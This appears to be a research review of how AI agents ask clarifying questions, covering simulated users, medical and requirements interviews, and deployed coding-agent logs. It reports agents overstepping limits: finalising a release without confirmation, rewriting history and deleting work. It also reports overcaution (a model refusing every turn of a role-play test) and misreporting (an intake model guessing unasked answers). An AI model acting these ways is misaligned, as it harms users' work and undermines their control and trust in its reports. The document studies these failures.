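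Simulated users who seem human don't necessarily produce realistic scores. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the simulated success rate was off by 21 points without a persona and by 34 points with the personas from Chopra and colleagues. Kantharuban and Mueller's method, which learns personas by comparing real conversations with simulated ones, cut the error to 12 points. But it did worse than no persona when the small model Llama 3.1 8B played the customer.

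### Simulated users who make agents look worse

Simulated users can be too hard as well as too easy. When Llama 3.1 8B played the customer with the evolved personas, the error was 45 points. The agent's success rate can't rise 45 points from 61%, so it must have fallen to about 16%.

Simulated users can be too passive, like the one in the piece-by-piece tests who never objects to a wrong guess. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that real users of agentic systems explicitly pointed out an error in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user turn. Those sessions averaged 99 tool calls, so any particular mistake might still go uncorrected. A simulated client who never volunteers anything is also too passive. In a real conversation, the woman who wants stock reports might mention her spreadsheets while complaining about her broker, giving the agent information it had forgotten to ask for.

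Some simulated users also forget part of what they came for, so the agent can't complete it. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated customers a list of their remaining goals and updated it every turn. In the shop tasks, this raised the same agent's success rate by 1.5 to 21 points, depending on which of six models played the customer. In the airline tasks, the success rate fell slightly with most of the models.

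The most extreme case of a simulated user failing is in *MIMESIS* (2026), where agents had to change a simulated person's mind. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the person in all 672 turns, and every agent scored zero. Simulated users make fewer errors in some other tests. Two annotators checked 194 conversations for *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a customer-service test, and found four in which the simulated user made mistakes that could have caused a correct agent to fail.

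### Judges that decide whether a question counts

The models that judge questions in HiL-Bench and ReqElicitGym sometimes reject good ones, but the definition of a good question can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests legal advice using 432 Chinese civil judgments. Its judge, DeepSeek-R1, accepts a question if it is relevant to the point in dispute and the facts on file can answer it. Claude Opus 5 did best, asking an acceptable question in 74% of incomplete consultations. DeepSeek-R1 would probably reject a lawyer's sensible question about something the court record never mentions. But each model had up to two attempts and needed only one acceptable question, so it could pass after missing several important facts.

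Judges also overlook errors. In phone-support tasks, the software records whether the simulated user took each required action, so Jain and Sandhu could check this without a judge. The user failed to take a required action in 54 conversations, but Claude Opus 4.8, the judge, gave the user full marks in 23 of them.

Huang's judge found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate set of labelled conversations, though it was right about 86% of the time when it flagged one. These misses could distort the comparison if they were more common with real users than with simulated ones. The judge sometimes missed a disagreement when a person simply sent a short request again, whereas a model playing the user would be more likely to explain the disagreement in full. When another model judged 100 conversations, the difference between Luna and real users almost disappeared.

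An automatic checker can flag things that people don't mind. In *ToolTurns* (2026), one found defects in 42.7% of simulated users' turns. It flagged formulaic phrasing most often, but people showed no clear preference for turns rewritten to remove it. They did prefer turns that fixed repetition or moved the task forward.

AI judges that rate whole conversations tend to rate the experience higher than people do. On a three-option question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 steps above people's. It rated task success slightly lower than people did, so a single correction wouldn't fix all its ratings.

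### Scores that are probably too high or too low

Success rates in customer-service tests are probably too high when the simulated user is cooperative and gives information early. Agents in those tests probably also ask fewer questions than they would with real people, because the user has already given them the information they need. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, agents asked a question in 56.3% of their turns with people and 51.8% of their turns with simulated users.

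Coverage in ReqElicitGym probably underestimates what an agent would learn from a talkative client, who would volunteer some of her requirements. It may overestimate what the agent would learn from a client who hasn't decided what she wants. HiL-Bench also has errors in both directions, because its simulated human volunteers nothing but keeps replying however many questions the agent asks. Nobody has run either test with real people, so the net effect is unknown.

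Losses are probably smaller than in the piece-by-piece tests when users correct mistakes promptly, but may be about the same when users add details without reading the agent's replies.

Comparisons between agents are more reliable than individual scores, provided the agents face the same simulated user. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments in tutoring and writing when the simulated users had detailed profiles. Switching the simulated user changes scores much more in some tests than in others. Jain and Sandhu's agent scored from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer, while in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, the standard deviation across simulated users was only 2.2 points. A five-point lead therefore means little if two companies tested their agents with different simulated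 users.

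## Interviews with real people and patients

A few studies have had language models interview people at length or let people consult them about an illness, with seemingly conflicting results. In a Google trial, a medical AI took patients' histories at least as well as doctors did. In an Oxford-led trial, members of the public who consulted chatbots about symptoms were worse at naming the likely illness than people who looked it up themselves. Much of the difference comes from who led the conversation and how well prepared the person was.

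### Students playing clients

In *LLMREI* (July 2025), Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang used GPT-4o as a requirements analyst. One version had a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", and the other had a long prompt with a five-step interview guide. The researchers reported 33 typed interviews with students who played either the owner of a hair and nail salon or the manager of three ski resorts. Jin and colleagues later used the same scenarios to check their simulated client.

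In early trials, the model behaved like an assistant and kept asking the user for input instead of leading the conversation. When the researchers told it to ask about the business and the project, it sometimes asked too many questions at once, so the final instructions limit it to one question at a time, or two on the same topic.

The researchers listed 12 requirements for the ski resorts and 8 for the salon. With the short prompt, the chatbot fully recovered 61% of them on average and partly recovered another 13%. The 74% recovery rate that some people quote combines the two. Even 61% is far more than in ReqElicitGym, where no model found more than about a third of the requirements.

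The task was easier, though, because each student had just read a description of the role, and the list of requirements came from that description. The students could also volunteer information. When the chatbot asked one of them about staff roles and access rights, the student listed local managers, ski teachers, front desks, inventory, marketing, rentals and housekeeping. The same student couldn't name the resorts' existing software, presumably because the description didn't mention it, and promised to check with the team. A real manager would probably have known. Korn and colleagues also looked for the requirements in a summary of each interview, so a requirement that came up in conversation but not in the summary counted as missed.

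The long prompt recovered less than the short one, and two of the salon's requirements did not come up in any of its six salon interviews. It also produced more stock questions. About 60% of the short prompt's questions either built on what the student had said or introduced a new idea, compared with 43% of the long prompt's.

When the chatbot suggests new ideas, students can agree to features that a real client might never use. For example, it asked one student playing a salon owner about appointment reminders, loyalty programmes and feedback collection. In another interview, it asked how a customer would make a booking. The student wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot described the process for them. A requirement recorded that way may reflect the model's assumptions more than the client's wishes.

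Korn and colleagues conclude that the chatbots made about as many mistakes as human interviewers, based on students' ratings rather than a count of individual mistakes. Each student read the transcript of someone else's interview and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it contained various typical errors, such as very long questions. Students disagreed that an error was present in 64% of ratings for the long prompt and 59% for the short one. The ratings of human interviewers came from an earlier study of 18 interviews, conducted by students who had trained to avoid these errors. Different people rated those interviews, and the comparison leaves out errors that a chatbot can't make, such as speaking unclearly. It's reasonable to conclude that the chatbot was roughly as competent as a trained student, but we can't conclude much about how it compares with professional analysts.

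### More questions and more text

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, in *Can AI interview?* (October 2026), made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning students to a human or an AI interviewer. They analysed 41 interviews about times when students had needed help with their studies. Both kinds of interviewer used the same chat window and list of main questions. The AI could rephrase those questions and add follow-ups, but it didn't choose the topics. It ran on OpenHermes 2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters. The two human interviewers had training but weren't experts.

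| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Time to write the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI got 65% more text from the students than human interviewers did, mainly because it typed faster. A typical interview took about 29 minutes with the AI and 28 with a human. The number of questions also depended on the researchers' limit of 44, which seven of the 20 AI interviews reached.

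Students wrote 34% more per answer for the human interviewers, but this could be chance. Guven and colleagues say that the difference was not significant after they corrected for nine comparisons. Their corrected figures imply an original p-value of about 0.10, so it wasn't significant before the correction either.

More text doesn't necessarily contain more information. In the stock-site example, the 28-character remark "compliance forbids downloads" could overturn the whole plan, while several hundred characters about the client's broker would change nothing. A person asked a fourth follow-up about the same event may also only rephrase her earlier answers. Guven and colleagues acknowledge that length can reflect wordiness as much as depth. They had no list of facts to recover, so they couldn't measure recall.

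The study's closest measure of content is specificity, or how much concrete detail an answer gives. It was about the same for both interviewers, but the study is too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points on the five-point scale. If the AI got twice as many answers and they were equally specific, it probably collected more detail in total. But some of the extra questions may have been unwelcome. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, and nobody skipped a question from a human.

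The AI's speed may have had a clearer benefit that the results don't show. The interviews originally included a third topic, about asking for help and not getting it, but the researchers dropped it after three days because the human interviewers rarely reached it in the half-hour slot. Covering an extra topic is better evidence than a higher character count that an interview collected more information.

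(*AInterviewer*, a 2026 paper by Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, describes the software and summarises the same experiment, so it isn't a second study. The team is now testing a larger model, which it says writes better follow-up questions.)

### Actors with prepared answers

The strongest results for AI interviewers come from medicine. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) tested a video version of AMIE, a Google system that questions patients and suggests diagnoses. This version uses Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three roles. One part talks to the patient. Another keeps a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of things still to find out, such as when a chest pain began and whether it spreads. The third monitors the video and audio for signs such as a cough. In tests with simulated patients,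 the full system scored 87% and the talking part alone scored 71%. The gain fits the finding that a checklist improved requirements interviews.

In the main study, 15 professional actors performed 100 medical cases. They presented each case to AMIE by video, to AMIE by text chat and to one of ten doctors by video. Twenty other doctors graded the consultations against a checklist for each case. On history-taking, which includes asking about symptoms, risk factors and warning signs, AMIE scored 86% and the doctors 78%. Both took about nine minutes per consultation. On observing and examining the patient, AMIE scored 74% and the doctors 47%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%.

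A smaller pilot with 20 other cases also included doctors who typed or used only their voices. No doctor graded the pilot, which people often confuse with the main study. Gemini 3.0 Flash, from the same family as the models in AMIE, scored it instead.

| Study | Conversation | Who scored it | AMIE, history-taking | Doctors, history-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 20 cases | Text | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.3% | 57.5% |
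| Pilot, 20 cases | Voice | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Pilot, 20 cases | Video | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 81.7% | 72.5% |
| Main study, 100 cases | Video | Doctors | 86% | 78% |

The pilot had so few cases that the differences between AMIE and the doctors in voice and video could easily be due to chance. The doctors scored 20 points lower when they had to type, while AMIE did equally well in text and voice. Nagda and colleagues say that earlier comparisons by text chat may have underestimated doctors, who are more used to phone and video consultations.

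The actors made the interviewers' job easier than real patients would. In one case, Maria Lopez has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week. The actor's notes have a section headed "Info to be Given if Asked", which lists that she has taken ibuprofen almost every day for two weeks because of a sore knee. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, and the correct diagnosis is gastritis. The actor knows from the notes to mention the ibuprofen if AMIE asks about medicines, but a real patient might leave it out because she thinks of it as something for her knee.

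The comparison may have favoured AMIE in other ways. The doctors had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face, which probably made it harder for them to build trust. The graders weren't told which consultations were AMIE's, but its voice was audibly synthetic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### Patients with a booked appointment

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) reports on 100 patients of a primary care practice at a Boston teaching hospital. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. A doctor watched every chat over a video call and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to.

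Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's records. AMIE had listed it among up to seven possibilities for 90% of the 98 patients they analysed. It was in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the patients' doctors received its list before the appointment and could have taken a diagnosis from it. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis.

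Doctors who graded the transcripts seldom found fault with the history-taking. They gave unfavourable ratings for family history in four cases, past illnesses in two and medication in one. But if AMIE asked a reasonable question and the patient forgot to mention a drug, the graders could not have known that from the transcript.

There is some direct evidence that the chats brought out things the clinic didn't know. Two other patients wanted to discuss something different from the complaint in their records. One concern involved a pregnancy and the other mental health. The study excluded both topics, so its results don't include these patients. The supervising doctors also said AMIE could steer rambling accounts back to the important details. In tests by Shim and colleagues, customer-service agents handled digressions much worse, though those agents used older and mostly smaller models.

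The patients' own doctors returned a full survey for 44 appointments before which they had read the transcript. They found it helpful in 75% of those cases, and several said they could spend the visit checking information instead of gathering it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more the doctors learned than they would have from an ordinary visit.

These patients were also easier to interview than most. They spoke English, had a single complaint that wasn't an emergency, owned a computer and were willing to take part for $25, later $50. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly and had longer medical histories.

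### Answers to questions nobody asked

A medical form can be completed even when the interviewer never asked some of its questions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, looked for this problem in first psychiatric interviews with simulated patients. Six human psychiatrists and psychologists each conducted one typed interview of up to 20 minutes, and GPT-4o conducted ten interviews of about the same number of messages. The form has ten items, such as whether the patient has children, drinks alcohol or has had psychiatric treatment.

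| Result | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Items left unclear or unaddressed | 50% | 22% |
| Facts present in the case that the interview recovered | 7 of 18 | 22 of 25 |
| Topics never raised but answered anyway | 5 of 18 | 21 of 37 |
| Safety concern identified | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Identified concerns explored in detail | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

GPT-4o left fewer items open than the clinicians did, partly because it gathered more information and partly because it guessed. If answers on topics that never came up were counted as open, the share of open items would rise from 22% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 58% for the clinicians, so guessing accounts for about half of the gap between them.

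Nearly all the guesses were correct, because every one was "no" and most were on items where "no" is the usual answer, such as unusual drug use. The few wrong guesses are dangerous because a doctor who reads "no" on the form can't tell whether the patient said it or the software guessed it. Marking the item "not asked" would prompt the doctor to ask.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the form from every transcript, including the clinicians', so that they could compare the two groups. Some of the guesses may therefore have come from the model that filled in the form rather than the one that conducted the interview. This may not matter much in practice, since a real intake system would probably use a language model for both jobs.

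The safety results show a more serious weakness. GPT-4o usually asked about self-harm, but in six of its ten interviews the patient disclosed something worrying and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it. In one case, the patient denied any plan but admitted to sometimes being tired of everything, and the model next asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similarly evasive reply stayed on the subject for six messages in a row and asked again when the patient struggled to explain.

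That persistence helps to explain why the clinicians completed fewer items. They had 20 minutes for a conversation that routinely takes more than an hour at their hospital, Johns Hopkins, so sending six messages about risk left less time to ask about tobacco or living arrangements. Scoring by completed items penalizes this. The exact percentages mean little because the study had only 16 interviews, two simulated patients and a model from 2024, but a hospital could use the same approach to check a newer system for guesses and missed warnings.

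### When the public leads the conversation

The results look much worse when ordinary people decide what to tell a chatbot. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave them written descriptions of everyday medical problems, usually two each. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now old.

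When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, GPT-4o did so 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The average rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when the models had to converse with participants, and by at least another 34 points between the models' responses and the participants' final answers.

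The first loss occurred because participants left out information and the models didn't always draw it out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but in the other nine no further symptoms came up. The participants had the complete description in front of them, but the researchers had deliberately included irrelevant details about diet, habits and medical history. Participants didn't always know which details mattered, a difficulty that doctors expect in patients and address by asking questions.

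Some participants narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One held back information to test the model's suggestions later. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing too much on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

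The second loss happened after the models had given useful information. They mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. A model that had learned more about the symptoms could have offered a shorter and more accurate list, but better questions would not fix how participants chose from it.

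The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a chatbot. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the real ones. Their scores on each problem were unrelated to the real participants' scores, so they didn't help predict which problems real people would find hard.

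### Why the results differ

Newer models explain some of the contrast between Google's results and Oxford's, but the older studies also differ from one another, even though three of them used GPT-4o. In *LLMREI* and the psychiatric study, GPT-4o was instructed to conduct an interview and recovered most of the information it was meant to collect. In the Oxford-led trial, people came to it with questions and it answered them. Korn and colleagues found that GPT-4o had to be pushed out of the assistant's role before it would lead a conversation, so it's not surprising that members of the public seldom got a proper medical interview from it. AMIE goes beyond an instruction to ask questions. In the clinic, it finished taking the history before offering a diagnosis, and summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it.

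The studies also measure success at different points. Google's researchers graded AMIE's own list of diagnoses, so a patient who misunderstood or ignored the list couldn't lower the score. AMIE's 90% is therefore better compared with the 66% to 73% of Oxford conversations in which the chatbots named a relevant condition than with the 34.5% that Oxford's participants achieved. Even that comparison favours AMIE, because it could list seven possibilities while the chatbots mentioned about two. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the final one for 75% of patients. The cases and the marking differ too much to say which did better, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 90% and 34.5%.

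The people answering the questions had different reasons to make an effort. The clinic's patients were ill, had an appointment coming up and knew that a doctor was watching. The actors had rehearsed their answers. Participants in the Oxford study were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms from a written description. People with real symptoms would probably take more care, but they might also be frightened, and they would have no description to consult.

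People may also make less effort for a machine. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, asked 500 people to describe the symptoms of common illnesses. Those who believed they were writing to a chatbot gave descriptions less useful for judging urgency than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. A language model rated the descriptions, using measures that doctors had checked. The researchers recommend showing people examples of good descriptions and programming the AI to ask for missing details, Gunnar Bartsch reports for the University of Würzburg. Google's main study used actors with prepared answers, who wouldn't show this effect, so it probably underestimates how much a chatbot needs to ask.

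Time limits mostly hurt the human interviewers. Typing slowed them down in the Copenhagen interviews and in AMIE's pilot, and the psychiatric clinicians had less than half their usual time. In an earlier trial of that study, clinicians had eight minutes per patient and often ran out of time. The main AMIE study is fairer in this respect because both sides could speak and took about equally long, and the AI led by eight points in history-taking. In the Oxford-led trial, participants could send unlimited messages, but they could also stop as soon as they had an answer that seemed good enough, even if they hadn't mentioned every important symptom to the chatbot.

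## What logs of deployed coding agents show

The best evidence of how often coding agents ask questions outside of tests comes from conversations that some programmers publish in full along with their code. These programmers have their own work to finish, whereas the students in *LLMREI* pretended to own a hair salon and the volunteers in the Oxford-led trial had imaginary symptoms.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who installed Entire, a tool that saves their conversations with coding agents in public code repositories. The September version has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 people. About 69% of the sessions are with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

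Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Sessions in the first release, in April, averaged about ten prompts, so a 3% rate means roughly one question every three sessions. Experiments often report higher rates, such as the 5% to 32% in AM-BENCH, but those are shares of whole runs, and the researchers deliberately degraded the instructions.

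The 46% covers all pushback, including corrections, refusals such as "undo that", reports that the code doesn't work, and changes of mind such as "on second thought, skip the tests". Asking a question can't prevent some of these, such as reports of ordinary bugs, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the agent should have asked one. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labeled the messages. On 100 test messages, it agreed with the human label for whether a message was pushback 79% of the time.

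### Anthropic's higher figure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells content-management software, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. These percentages are second-hand. Anthropic's text doesn't state them, but they are consistent with it and probably come from Anthropic's chart.

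| | Baumann and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Almost 18,000 that developers shared | 500,000 from ordinary interactive use |
| Period | January to September 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Tasks | All | The most complex |
| Claude asked for clarification | 3.0–3.2% of turns | 16.4% of turns |
| User interrupted | 3.5–5.2% of turns | 7.1% of turns |

Clarifying questions differ by a factor of five, while interruptions differ by at most a factor of two, so whatever explains the gap must affect questions much more than interruptions.

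### Why the two figures differ

The most obvious reason for the gap is that one figure covers all tasks and the other only the hardest. Both sources support this explanation. In SWE-chat, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Anthropic reports that Claude asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, which puts its rate on the simplest below 8.2%. But complexity probably can't explain the whole gap. For Claude's rate on the simplest tasks to be as low as 3%, it would have to be less than a fifth of the rate on the hardest, and Anthropic would hardly describe a fivefold difference as "more than twice".

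The studies also seem to count different things. Baumann and colleagues identify clarification with AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that shows the user a set of possible answers. If they count only uses of that tool, they miss any question that Claude simply types at the end of a message. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for its stops, and the list is broad:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
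|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the same mix applied to the most complex tasks and the 16.4% included all these stops, Claude would ask about a vague request in about 2% of turns. Adding choices between approaches would bring the figure to about 8%. This calculation is rough because the mix covers tasks of every complexity, but it suggests that a broad definition could account for much of the difference.

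Plans also make the count less reliable. Claude Code has a mode in which it proposes a plan before changing anything, which lets the user correct a wrong assumption without Claude asking about it. In SWE-chat, the step that ends this mode makes up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Some of the interruptions the researchers counted may therefore be replies to a proposed plan. Anthropic also warns that this mode may have affected its results.

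The studies also divide turns differently, which has the opposite effect. In SWE-chat, a turn continues after a question asked through the tool, while Anthropic's turns end when Claude asks something. Splitting one turn into two lowers the share that contain a question, so this would make Anthropic's figure smaller.

The users may differ too. Baumann and colleagues class most of theirs as "expert nitpickers", who give precise technical instructions and may leave the agent less to ask about. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, so one company's habits have a large influence on the data. Anthropic doesn't report questions by user experience, but it reports that interruptions rise from about 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced ones. By that measure, SWE-chat users behave more like new users than experienced ones. Differences between the users remain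 a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it.

There is less evidence that the period or the model version is responsible. The two studies overlap in early 2026, and Baumann and colleagues found that the rate of questions stayed fairly stable from January to September, while new models came out. But neither study compares how often different model versions ask questions, so the averages could hide a difference between particular models.

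These percentages depend heavily on the sample and the method. The first release of SWE-chat, in April, put clarification at 1.4% of turns, less than half the September figure. If Claude's rate of asking really was stable all year, the increase must come from the added sessions or a change in how the researchers counted.

### Older chat logs

As early as 2023, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* reported that language models do too little of the checking that people do to make sure they understand each other. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looked for this checking in logs of ChatGPT models and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found that the assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs.

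The common summary of this result, that language models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, compares the assistants with their users, who have a different role. In the study's conversations where a person played the assistant and helped with tasks such as booking a restaurant, the human assistants also clarified in 2% of turns.

The difference was larger for follow-up questions, which the study counts separately. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The comparison is loose because the tasks in the datasets differ.

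Instead of asking clarifying questions, the chatbots often gave users more than they had reasonably requested. They did this in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. In a chat, this can substitute for a question because the user can skip whatever doesn't apply. It works less well for coding agents, since a website normally needs one working version of each feature.

### What developers had to correct

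*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) examined what goes wrong in 20,574 such sessions, dated from September 2024 to April 2026. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of them, including about two thirds of those where developers used an agent from the command line, so the two sources aren't independent. The other sessions come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, mostly from code editors such as Cursor.

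GPT-5.4 read each session and listed "misalignments", meaning breakdowns that the developer had complained about or corrected. In a second pass, it discarded almost half because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes, and 44.10% of those misreadings involved an underspecified request. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. The agent could have avoided this mistake by asking one question that offered both options.

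About 12% of all episodes were misreadings of underspecified requests, and such requests played a part in 15% when other kinds of failure are included. In 36%, the agent had clearly received an instruction and didn't follow it. An agent could ask excellent questions and still fail in this way if it ignored the answers.

The exact shares are uncertain. GPT-5.4's labels for the cause matched the experts' agreed labels 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 65% of the time before discussing their disagreements. For 27% of the episodes, the log didn't show the cause. Questions might also have helped with some failures with other labels. For example, agents sometimes treated a request to explain something as permission to change the code.

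Underspecified requests contributed to 18% of episodes in code editors and 11% on the command line. The overall rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of episodes involving misread intent also fell, but not within either setting, so the drop probably reflects the growing number of command-line sessions. The study therefore provides no evidence that agents improved faster at understanding requests than at other parts of the job.

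Tang and colleagues counted about 5 breakdowns for every 100 user messages on the command line. For many of the same sessions, the April release of SWE-chat reported pushback after 39% of turns. Both figures can be right, because one breakdown can cause several complaints and Tang and colleagues required stronger evidence. Either figure needs its definition stated when it is quoted as the failure rate of coding agents.

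The study also reports that 91.49% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back, while agents corrected themselves in 3%. The study's definition of an episode nearly guarantees this imbalance, because it includes only cases where the developer objected. An agent that noticed its own mistake first would usually not appear in the data.

### Developers who wanted fewer questions

Some developers complained instead that their agents kept asking for confirmation after being told to stop, sometimes after repeated objections. Tang and colleagues don't report how common this was. They count these cases among violations of explicit instructions, the most common type of failure, which occurred in 38% of episodes.

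The same category includes developers who wanted more confirmation. Some had told the agent to mark tasks as done only after they approved, but it didn't wait for their approval. In 11 episodes, the damage was hard to reverse, and in most of these an agent acted without authority. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to it.

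Asking for confirmation differs from asking what the user wants. "Shall I go ahead?" lets the user stop something dangerous, but it doesn't reveal whether she wants numbered pages, for example. An agent could constantly ask for permission and still never ask for the missing information that matters. This is a problem for any measure that combines the two kinds of question, as Anthropic's may do.

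Interruptions give a better hint of what agents failed to ask. In Anthropic's sample, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions and changed the requirements in 5%. Users could probably have provided at least some of that context earlier if Claude had asked. But the category doesn't separate facts the agent lacked from mistakes it made with facts it already had.

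### Wrong guesses that leave no trace

All these counts of pushback include only cases where someone objected. Suppose the client who wanted stock reports gets them as PDFs and copies the figures into a spreadsheet every week without complaining. The log would contain only a request and a finished job. Programmers can also fix the code themselves without mentioning it, and Tang and colleagues exclude such cases because the conversation doesn't show them.

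Users may be accepting more of agents' code without objecting. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Some users in these sessions presumably read the code closely, but others may notice an agent's wrong assumption only when the software doesn't work as intended. The share of agents' code that users kept was higher in the September release (59%) than in the April one (44%). This could mean that agents understood their users better or that users checked the code less.

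Other failures never enter the dataset. If a developer throws away everything an agent produced, there is nothing to commit, and Entire doesn't publish the session. The dataset may therefore be missing the worst misunderstandings, along with any sessions that users abandoned because the agent asked too many questions. It also excludes private company code, which may contain more undocumented conventions for an agent to ask about.

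Even a complete log couldn't show what an unasked question would have achieved. If a developer rejects the endless scrolling an agent built and asks for separate pages, we can see which question would have been relevant, but not whether she already knew what she wanted or realised it only when she saw the scrolling. We also can't tell how many useless questions the agent would have asked before that one.

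Answering that requires an experiment like LHAW, in which agents did the same tasks with and without someone to ask. Logs could make such experiments more realistic, and Baumann and colleagues suggest using their logs to build tests and train simulated users. A researcher could start from a developer's real first message, hide the facts that emerged in later corrections, and see whether an agent asks for them. The test would still leave out any gap the developer never noticed.

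## When a question is worth asking, and whether models can learn to judge it

Before it asks, an agent can estimate how much a question would help. Decision theorists call this estimate the value of information:

value of asking = expected result with the answer − expected result without it − cost of asking

An agent should ask a question when the value of asking is above zero. Suppose the agent building the stock site thinks there is a 70% chance that the client wants her reports as PDFs and a 30% chance that she wants spreadsheets. The right format is worth 100 points to her, while the wrong one loses her 40 points because she has to complain and wait for a new version. Answering a question uses 10 points' worth of her time and attention.

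guessing PDF: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58

asking: 100 − 10 = 90

Asking is better by 32 points. The advantage shrinks as the agent's confidence in its guess rises, and disappears at about 93%. If the client is so busy that the penalty for a question is 50 points, asking yields only 50 points, so the agent should guess, even though it will be wrong three times in ten.

How confident the agent should be before it acts without asking also depends on the damage a mistake would do. If the wrong format lost the client 400 points instead of 40, the agent should ask unless it was at least 98% sure.

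### Useless answers and false ones

The example so far assumes that the client always answers clearly and correctly. If she says "the usual" half the time, the agent has to guess anyway in those cases and has used up 10 points of her patience. Asking still averages 69 points, and it beats guessing as long as at least a quarter of her answers are useful.

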